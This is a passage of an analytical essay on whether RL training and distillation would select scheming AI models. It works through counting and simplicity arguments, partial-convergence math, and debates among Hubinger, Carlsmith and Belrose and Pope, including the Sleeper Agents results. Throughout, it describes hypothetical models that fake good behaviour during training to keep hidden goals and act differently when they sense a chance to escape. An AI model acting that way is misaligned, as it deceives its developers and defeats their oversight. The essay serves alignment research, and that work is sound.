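Even a very long run may not settle. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) found that accuracy rose and then fell abruptly under five common RL recipes, including two that penalised distance from a reference model. They attribute the collapse to training that concentrates on one strategy until the model can no longer use others it needs. They also proved that, in their simplified system, a fixed penalty can't prevent this concentration if the best strategy's reward edge is large enough compared with β. The concentration follows the same exponential rule as the table of odds.

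### Copying a teacher

The last stage of DeepSeek's post-training is on-policy distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher's probabilities on the student's own answers rather than to earn a higher reward. With a student π and one teacher π_T, training minimises KL(π‖π_T).

The student's starting model doesn't appear in that target, so full convergence would replace the student's initial preferences on the training tasks with the teacher's. If the teacher used pattern B once in a million answers because of an accident in its training, the student would learn to do the same.

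With several teachers on the same task, minimising Σ wᵢ KL(π‖πᵢ), with weights that add up to 1, gives

π(y) ∝ Π πᵢ(y)^wᵢ

The student's odds are a weighted geometric average of the teachers' odds. If two equally weighted teachers have B-to-A odds of 1 to 1,000,000 and 1 to 100, the student's odds are 1 to 10,000.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a final distillation stage with more than 40 teachers. The best teacher for each subject may come from a different stage of DeepSeek's model development, and some teachers have a different architecture from the student. DeepSeek may also change which teachers are active and the data mix during the stage. The finished model can therefore inherit the results of many separate training histories.

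Distillation can converge more cleanly than RL. With one teacher, the size of each update depends on ln(π_T/π), which is zero for every answer once the two models match. As Huang, Yan and colleagues point out, sampling noise then vanishes too, so it no longer makes the student drift. When student and teacher are far apart, however, the updates can be very noisy. Even a perfect match on the training tasks doesn't determine what the student does on other tasks, where its own pretraining may still matter.

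### Could RL find strategies the starting model almost never used?

A defender of low path dependence could reply that this overstates the starting model's influence, because its starting odds survive only between behaviours with equal reward. If a rare strategy earns more, a long enough run might find it and reinforce it until it largely replaces the original habits.

RL can reinforce a strategy only after the model has tried it. In Cheng and colleagues' 200-step run, the model wrote about 1.6 million responses, so a strategy it used once in a million responses would have appeared once or twice. In a run with a thousand times as many samples, strategies a thousand times rarer could appear, and exploration bonuses could make them appear sooner.

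Changing the reference model also helps. If a run converges and the developers then make the result the new reference and train to convergence again, n rounds give

π_n(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(n r(y)/β)

If pattern B earns 0.1 more reward than pattern A and β = 0.01, the odds of B over A would rise from 1:1,000,000 to about 1:45 after the first round and 485:1 after the second. NVIDIA's repeated resets worked in this direction, though those runs also changed the penalty. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang et al., 2026) describes a method that includes regular reference updates. But if A and B earn equal reward, repeated resets don't change their odds.

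Cheng and colleagues' comparison provides some evidence of new strategies. Of the 3,840 responses after RL, 487 (12.7%) used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 responses to the same question. On one coding question, all 16 original responses compared every pair of matching positions, while 11 of the 16 responses after RL used binary search.

The 12.7% overstates how much was new. A strategy that the original model used in 5% of its responses would have a 44% chance of not appearing in a sample of 16. Cheng and colleagues didn't compare the original responses with a second batch from the same model, which would also have contained some strategies missing from the first.

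Sampling the original model more times often shows that it already had an ability that RL seemed to add. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 at least once in 64 attempts, so on these problems RL had made existing solutions more likely.

On harder tasks, RL can let a model solve problems that the original model fails even with many attempts. In Cheng and colleagues' tests on a planning task called BoxNet, the original model solved 34% of problems within 1,024 attempts, and the maths-trained model solved 51%. But on AIME 2024, the share solved fell from 90% to 83% after training. Both changes could happen without any strategy appearing or disappearing completely. If a method's success rate rises from 1 in 10,000 attempts to 1 in 100, its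 chance of succeeding within 1,024 attempts rises from about 10% to almost 100%.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) provide stronger evidence for the reply in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They pretrained a small transformer on single steps in an artificial grammar, such as shortening "ae" to "c" and "bc" to "a". They then used RL to reward it for reducing long strings to the right symbol within a length limit. Solving the harder problems one step at a time would have exceeded the limit, so the model had to combine steps, for example by going straight from "bae" to "a".

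On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After RL, it could reliably solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. The combined steps began to spread only around iteration 5,000 and became more common than single steps at about iteration 12,500, so a shorter run would have missed most of this change.

A similar result held for a Qwen model with four billion parameters that simplified logic circuits. After RL, the model solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long for single steps, using 16 attempts each, while the starting model rarely solved such problems even with 1,024. The trained model also used a shortcut that training had never demonstrated or required. Abdulsalam and colleagues cite NVIDIA's ProRL as further evidence that a model can solve problems after prolonged RL that the starting model couldn't solve even with many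 attempts.

These strategies still depended on pretraining. When Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained the small transformer on fewer chains of shortening steps, RL never reliably developed the combined strategies. Including more shortening steps overall, but scattered among other steps, didn't help. RL could build strategies that the starting model almost never used, but only if pretraining had taught it to chain the component steps together.

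## What remains of counting and simplicity arguments if convergence is partial?

A training run can stop when it has only partly selected between schemers and honest models. The counting and simplicity arguments describe the outcome once that selection is complete. Their implications for a run that stops earlier depend heavily on how fast selection happens, and neither argument includes an estimate of that speed.

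### A model of partial settling

Imagine a very large number of runs of one recipe, all with the same loss, and let p be the share that are schemers at a given moment. As training continues, honest models turn into schemers at a rate s, and schemers turn into honest models at a rate h. The share changes at the rate

dp/dt = s(1 − p) − hp

so after a time t it is

p(t) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−kt)

where p₀ is the starting share, p∞ = s/(s + h) is the share after unlimited training, and k = s + h is the speed of settling. Time can mean steps, or one of the clocks that Das and colleagues proposed, such as the sum of the learning rates. At kt = 1, the runs have covered about 63% of the distance from the starting share to the final one.

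Suppose schemers have a 10-bit advantage, so their final odds are 1,024 to 1 and p∞ is 99.9%. Suppose also that only 1% of the runs are schemers at the start.

| Schemers' advantage | After unlimited training | kt = 0.1 | kt = 1 | kt = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5.7% | 32.0% | 49.7% |
| 10 bits | 99.9% | 10.4% | 63.5% | 99.2% |
| 10,000 bits | Almost exactly 100% | 10.4% | 63.6% | 99.3% |

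At kt = 0.1, a simplicity gap of 10 bits and one of 10,000 bits give the same share of schemers to within a hundredth of a percentage point, although Hubinger stresses in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that the difference between them matters a great deal. Removing the simplicity advantage would only lower the share from 10.4% to 5.7%.

This holds only if k doesn't depend on the size of the advantage, which might be true in a pure counting argument. If training hops at random from one well-performing model to another at a rate k, and a share f of those models are schemers, then s = kf and h = k(1 − f), which add up to k whatever f is. Having more possible schemers then changes where runs end up without changing how quickly they get there. A simplicity bias might instead move models faster when the advantage is larger. If k were proportional to the advantage, raising the advantage from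 10 bits to 10,000 would raise kt from 0.1 to 100, and practically every run would end with a schemer.

Nobody has measured k for scheming, and the nearest figures are for weights. When only weight decay acts on a difference in weights, kt equals the cumulative weight decay λΣη, which was about 9 in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's pretraining and about 0.00008 in the calculation for Cheng and colleagues' RL run. If motives changed at the same rate, the RL run would raise the share of schemers from 1% to 1.008%. But a goal that training keeps reinforcing could last much longer.

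When training settles slowly, most runs keep the kind of model they started with. If training favoured honest models by 10 bits but 99% of runs had started with schemers, about 90% of runs would still have schemers at kt = 0.1.

### The speed argument weakens too

The main argument against schemers at full convergence is that they have to do extra reasoning. If this disadvantage only decides between models that otherwise perform equally well, it needs training time to take effect, just as a simplicity advantage does.

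Carlsmith makes rough estimates of both effects. For speed, he imagines a network that can do at most 10,000 sequential reasoning steps for each input. If a schemer needs ten of them to work out that it should play along, it uses about 0.1% of its computation to do so. For simplicity, he supposes that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to store at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes up at most a million parameters, or 0.0001% of the model.

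Even that probably overstates what a schemer saves. It has to understand honesty and reward to fake good behaviour, so it needs the same concepts as an honest model. It can save parameters only in specifying which concept it uses as its goal. Carlsmith estimates that 50 bits can pick out any one of 2⁵⁰ concepts. At one parameter per bit, a simpler goal would save at most 50 parameters out of a trillion.

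These estimates support Carlsmith's guess that a schemer's extra computation matters more than its simplicity advantage. The comparison is uncertain because nobody knows how strongly gradient descent selects for saving computation relative to saving parameters. Carlsmith also thinks both effects could easily be "in the noise" compared with other choices developers make, including how early they stop training.

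How much early stopping weakens an effect depends on whether the effect works through reward. Carlsmith separates properties that help a model earn reward from properties that training favours for their own sake. If a schemer's extra reasoning leaves it with less computation for the task, its score drops and the gradient pushes against it directly. Simplicity also affects reward if a simpler goal frees parameters that the model can use to score higher. In RL, reward changes a model far faster than weight decay does, so effects that work through reward could matter even in a short run, while effects that only break ties between models that score equally well would have almost no time to act.

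A schemer could avoid most of the repeated computation by storing the conclusion "do well in training" instead of deriving it again for every input. But Carlsmith points out that gradient descent might then keep the stored conclusion and discard the goal that led to it, which would leave a model that simply tries to do well in training.

Partial convergence also helps the case for scheming in one respect. In the usual account, a schemer behaves as training rewards so that training won't change its goal. But if training eventually replaces every goal with the simplest one, the schemer's goal will be replaced too, and a model that knew this would have less reason to scheme. Hubinger answered, in discussion with Carlsmith, that the model might think its own goal could be the one training favours. Carlsmith doubts that this would persuade a model that can tell its goal isn't the simplest. If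 training stops long before goals settle, the problem mostly goes away, because scheming could then preserve the goal until deployment.

### Simple from where?

A bias towards simplicity can affect a run long before it converges, because networks tend to learn simple patterns first. Belrose and colleagues showed in 2024 that, early in training, networks do well on artificial data that matches only simple statistics of the real data, such as averages and correlations between pairs of values. They lose this ability later, as they come to rely on more complex patterns. The Pythia models that Fehlauer and colleagues compared learned how common each token is before learning to use context.

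*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* describes how a feature that forms early can "screen off" other ways of doing the same job, keeping the network from learning them. Once the early feature does the job well enough, the gradient does little to build a second one, even if the second would have been simpler in the end.

The simplicity argument for schemers is about finished models, regardless of the order in which they learned things. Carlsmith points out that if the simplest long-term goal were maximising hydrogen, a strong enough simplicity bias that didn't depend on the training path would produce a model with that goal, even if training had been entirely about gold coins. He finds this hard to believe. Most stories about schemers instead involve goals connected to the training tasks, such as getting gold coins for all time.

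In a run that stops early, the relevant quantity is how much training would have to change the current model to give it a particular goal. Suppose "maximise hydrogen" takes 10 bits to specify from scratch and "get gold coins for all time" takes 20. If the model already pursues gold coins in the current task, the gold coin goal might be only 2 bits away, while the hydrogen goal is still 10 bits away. Training would then have to change the model less to give it the goal that is more complex from scratch.

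Carlsmith discusses an argument for scheming based on this kind of closeness. If a model comes to understand that it is in training while its goal still earns less than the maximum reward, gradient descent will tend to move it to the nearest goal that earns the maximum. Since so many goals lead to scheming, one of them is probably nearby. The number of schemer-like goals still matters in this argument, but only because a larger number makes it more likely that one is nearby.

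But honest goals may also be close to the model's current goal. A model trained to collect gold coins might have learned to collect round gold things. Teaching it to exclude round gold things that aren't coins could be as easy as making it care about the distant future, and earlier training has already pushed it in that direction. Gradient descent also changes a model in small steps, each of which has to improve performance. It is unclear whether a model can become a schemer gradually, since a goal that extends only slightly beyond the current task may give it little reason to fake good behavior in training.

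Simplicity and speed might matter most near the start of training. Carlsmith mentions that using slightly fewer parameters or less computation helps a weak model more than a strong one, because the weak model has less to spare. If so, these biases could influence which goal forms first but do little to change it later. The simplicity argument would then be a claim about early training, and nobody could test it by comparing finished models alone.

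### When the models don't tie

The original arguments compare only models that perform perfectly. Most published RL runs ended before their scores stopped rising, so many of the models they could have produced earn different amounts of reward.

In *On "slack" in training*, Carlsmith uses "slack" to mean the room that training leaves for a model to get less than maximal reward. Low-slack training is like a firm that immediately fires anyone whose profits fall behind, while high-slack training is like one that lets people take long lunches and work on pet projects, provided they sometimes make money. He guesses that pretraining has less slack than RL fine-tuning, and that developers could reduce slack by training for longer and on more data.

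If training leaves a lot of slack, it could produce many more kinds of model. A model trained to collect gold coins might sometimes chase red objects instead, or waste time thinking before it moves. Hubinger's three kinds don't include such models. There could be far more of these imperfect models than schemers, so even if possible schemers outnumber possible honest models, it would no longer follow that training probably produces a schemer.

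Longer training wouldn't remove every unintended goal. Suppose the intended goal is to collect coins, and every gold object in training is a coin. A model whose goal is to collect gold objects of any kind then earns full reward, however strongly training selects for performance. Developers can expose that goal only by adding examples where the two goals lead to different behavior, such as a gold cupcake that is easier to reach than a coin.

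A small difference in reward can outweigh a large advantage in numbers. At the KL-penalised optimum with β = 0.01, a reward difference of 0.07 multiplies the odds by e⁷, or about 1,100, which slightly more than offsets a 10-bit advantage in numbers. If a run stops early, the reward difference won't have had its full effect, but tie-breakers such as weight decay will have had even less effect.

The edge could favour schemers or non-schemers. In Hubinger's high path dependence story, a model's performance jumps when it becomes a schemer, so training might select schemers. That would be a reason to worry, but it wouldn't depend on how many possible schemers there are or how simple their goals are.

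Carlsmith also considers whether honest models might perform better than schemers. He imagines two equally able people who stack bricks for a million years, one because they love stacking bricks and the other for wages to make paperclips. He would bet on the first to stack better, having developed a feel for bricks and not needing to reason about why they matter. He calls the argument speculative and gives it little weight, because people also do well at many jobs they do only for money.

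### Not all goals start out equally likely

If two goals earn equal reward, RL may leave their relative odds roughly the same as in the starting model. To estimate how likely a schemer is, we would then add up the starting probabilities of all the goals that lead to scheming, instead of giving every goal equal weight.

Suppose 1,000 goals lead to scheming, one leads to honest behaviour, and all earn the same reward. A simple count favours schemers by 1,000 to 1. But suppose the starting model had a one-in-a-million chance of developing each scheming goal and a 10% chance of developing the honest one. The scheming goals then have a combined chance of 0.1%, which favours honesty by 100 to 1. Adding a billion more scheming goals to the list makes no difference if the starting model would practically never develop any of them.

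Starting probabilities could also favour scheming. If pretraining made one scheming goal 20% likely, that goal alone would be twice as likely as the honest one. Either way, researchers would learn more by finding out which goals pretraining makes likely than by counting possible goals.

### Are counting arguments sound at all?

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue that counting arguments would fail even if training ran forever. They compare them to a parallel argument about overfitting. A network that generalises must behave in a specific way on new data, while one that overfits can do almost anything, so there are far more ways to overfit. By the same logic, training should nearly always produce a network that overfits, but in practice trained networks often generalise well.

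One example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. The number of tables that assign a sum to every pair and match all the examples has about 430 million digits. Almost all of these tables give wrong answers for almost every new pair, but real networks still learn to generalise.

Networks can represent bad solutions, which fit the training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues that show this. The experimenters rewarded networks for failing on a second set of data, which produced networks that were almost perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. These bad networks were often close in weight space to the good ones that ordinary training finds.

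Belrose and Pope object that counting arguments rely on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no known reason to favour one. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the outcomes. Treating a die's six faces as equally likely gives each a probability of one sixth, but treating all its orientations in space as equally likely implies that dice often come to rest on a corner. They argue that without a reason to treat individual goals as equally likely, the number of schemer-like goals is no evidence of how likely a model is to scheme.

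They also question whether a model has a separate goal that training could swap for another. They think a model learns many habits that depend on the situation, and people then describe the result as pursuing a goal. They imagine a hospital system that generates surgical plans and picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. They argue that searching through more plans would turn up ones that exploit flaws in the system's lawsuit predictor, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than lead the system to plot to blackmail the hospital.

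The example shows that an internal score doesn't have to produce a coherent long-term goal. It is less convincing for AI agents that developers train on long tasks, where planning ahead earns reward. Carlsmith replies that people often act on explicit goals, such as buying a plane ticket because they want to go to New York, and that AI systems might do the same. He agrees that scheming would be a much stranger idea if models had goals only in a loose sense.

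Belrose and Pope add that the biases of real networks probably work against schemers. Deep networks behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning harder to learn. Networks also tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour drastically when it notices a subtle sign that it can escape. These biases could matter even without full convergence. But capable language models already carry out long chains of reasoning, and a single word such as "not" can reverse their answers, so neither bias is strong enough to rule schemers out.

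### Hubinger's reply

In the comments on the essay, Hubinger agreed that the overfitting argument fails, but said its mistake is to count functions rather than the programs that could produce them. If each bit of a program is chosen by a coin flip, a simple rule that needs 100 particular bits turns up with probability 2^(−100), whatever bits follow them. If memorising the data needs 200 particular bits, all the programs that memorise it, however they treat new data, have a combined probability of only 2^(−200). The simple rule is therefore more likely than memorisation, as it is in practice.

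Hubinger then applied the same method to scheming. Suppose the simplest honest goal takes 30 bits to specify, making a goal long-term takes 20 bits, and specifying which long-term goal it is takes another 25. Each scheming goal then takes 45 bits, so it is more complex than the honest goal. But any long-term goal will do for scheming, so the last 25 bits can take any value. Schemers as a class therefore have a probability of 2^(−20), compared with 2^(−30) for the honest goal, a 10-bit advantage.

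This answers the overfitting objection, because the same method predicts generalisation in one case and scheming in the other. It also separates the counting argument from the simplicity argument, since schemers can be more likely as a class even if each one is more complex. But the result depends entirely on the assumption that making a goal long-term takes fewer bits than specifying the honest goal. Another commenter pointed out that Hubinger had also left out goals that aren't exactly what developers want but don't lead to scheming, such as close stand-ins for reward. Hubinger agreed that including them would complicate the calculation.

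One of the essay's authors objected that this method is no longer indifferent, because it gives exponentially more weight to short programs, and that neural networks aren't much like randomly written programs. Both sides agreed that counting functions equally would be a mistake. Hubinger accepted counting settings of a network's weights instead in principle, but thought researchers didn't yet understand these settings well enough to do it.

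Even if Hubinger's calculation is right, it gives only p∞. It applies to a real run if the run has settled, or if training finds each class in proportion to its probability from the beginning. Belrose and Pope's objection to indifference doesn't depend on convergence, because longer training can't justify the 10-bit figure if it has no basis.

Hubinger also offered some evidence from the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, in which he and others deliberately trained language models to behave deceptively and then gave them safety training. The deceptive reasoning disappeared in small models but persisted in large ones. In the two-class model, this means that the rate h at which schemers turn honest was low in the large models, at least for the amount of safety training they received. Critics in the discussion replied that the experimenters had trained the deception in directly, and that deception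 a model develops to pursue its own goal might be easier or harder to remove. Hubinger conceded that it was too strong to say the results "disprove" the idea that training removes deception by default.

### Carlsmith's more cautious count

In his "hazy" counting argument, Carlsmith claims only that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to expect otherwise. This argument doesn't rely on every model being equally likely.

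In reply to Belrose and Pope, he imagines that Bob went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, a Chinese restaurant is a reasonable guess, even though nobody thinks he chose at random. Suppose we then learn that Bob went golfing last week, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. We would have guessed wrong about golf by counting venues, but that doesn't justify being sure that he avoided the Chinese restaurants.

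Similarly, Carlsmith says, the fact that networks don't usually overfit doesn't show that they rarely scheme, unless whatever steers training away from overfitting also steers it away from scheming. The obvious candidate is a preference for simplicity, which might favour schemers. Belrose and Pope reply with a hazy argument for overfitting that sounds as reasonable as the one for scheming but leads to a false conclusion. Carlsmith accepts that, before seeing the evidence, one should have taken overfitting seriously.

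This version survives partial convergence better than the strict one because it doesn't require training to settle at all. But its conclusion is also much weaker. Carlsmith describes it as a move towards agnosticism, and he would abandon it if there were good evidence that training disfavours schemers. The evidence about partial convergence mostly shows that the starting model and the course of training matter, which is a reason to study them but doesn't justify confidence that training favours or disfavours schemers.

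### The best case for each side

A defender of the low path dependence arguments could say that training doesn't need to settle, because volume in weight space determines the outcome from the start. In the two-class model, p₀ would then equal p∞, so the share of schemers would already be final when the models first fit the data, and k would be irrelevant. Mingard and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers give this idea some support. If the schemers' advantage is thousands of bits, gradient descent could differ greatly from random sampling and still almost always produce a schemer.

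The defender could add that future runs may settle much further. Developers have been increasing RL compute quickly, large language models seem to become alike faster than small ones, and modern optimisers can erase much of a network's starting weights. Hubinger also argues that larger networks have a stronger bias towards simplicity, because their extra computation makes more algorithms available to training and makes an algorithm's speed matter less. If these changes raised kt from 0.1 to 5, the share of schemers in the example would rise from 10% to 99%.

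That case has two weak points. The volume experiments didn't involve goals, and RL starts from a pretrained model, not from random weights. So even if volume explains what pretraining produces, schemers would have to be common among pretrained models for volume to make them common after RL. More RL compute also helps less than it might seem, because weight decay would still have very little time to act.

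A critic could accept that schemers have a large advantage at full convergence but deny that it matters for current training. Pretraining may erase most of the starting weights, but it mainly rewards predicting text, and Hubinger himself doubts that it produces schemers. RL rewards the behaviour a schemer would fake, but it stops too early for tie-breakers to determine whether training produces a schemer or an honest model with the same reward. The outcome then depends on which goals the pretrained model was likely to develop and which of them earned more reward. A critic who also accepts Belrose and Pope's objection would add that nobody has a sound way to calculate the schemers' advantage.

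That is a strong case against the low path dependence arguments, but it doesn't show that scheming is unlikely. Belrose and Pope put the chance at perhaps 0.1% or less, while Carlsmith estimates about 25% for a goal-directed model that understands its situation and was trained with standard methods. Part of the gap comes from arguments that Belrose and Pope's essay doesn't address. Carlsmith describes two that don't require training to converge. A model could pick up an ambitious long-term goal by chance, or training could turn it into a schemer because that is the nearest way to improve its performance.

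### Interpolating between the two worlds

Hubinger suggested that if the truth lies between high and low path dependence, one might interpolate between his arguments for each. The settling formula is one way to do so. Rearranged, it reads

p(t) = (1 − e^(−kt))p∞ + e^(−kt)p₀

The first term is the answer under low path dependence, and the second is the share of schemers that early training happened to produce. The first term's weight is about 10% at kt = 0.1, 63% at kt = 1 and 99% at kt = 5.

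A single weight would be enough only if every property of a model settled at the same speed. That seems unlikely, since the predictions of even the larger Pythia models came to agree much better on common words than on rare ones. Someone who estimated the weight from overall scores could therefore greatly overestimate how far a model's goals had settled.

"Between high and low path dependence" can also mean several things. Hebbar and Hubinger distinguish how well a half-trained model predicts the finished one from how well one run predicts another. Putting path dependence on a single scale assumes that when one kind of prediction works well, the other works badly, which Hebbar and Hubinger leave open. Hubinger allows that both could work well at once, if similar runs follow the same course and each model's early state also predicts its final one.

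The difference matters because scheming requires several properties together. Suppose a schemer needs both an understanding of its situation and a long-term goal, and that 1% of models have each property at the start of training and all would have it after unlimited training. If understanding settles quickly, with kt = 5, and goals settle slowly, with kt = 0.1, then about 99% of models will understand their situation but only about 10% will have a long-term goal. If the two properties are independent, about 10% of models will have both. Using the average of the two mixing weights for both properties would overestimate this share at 30%.
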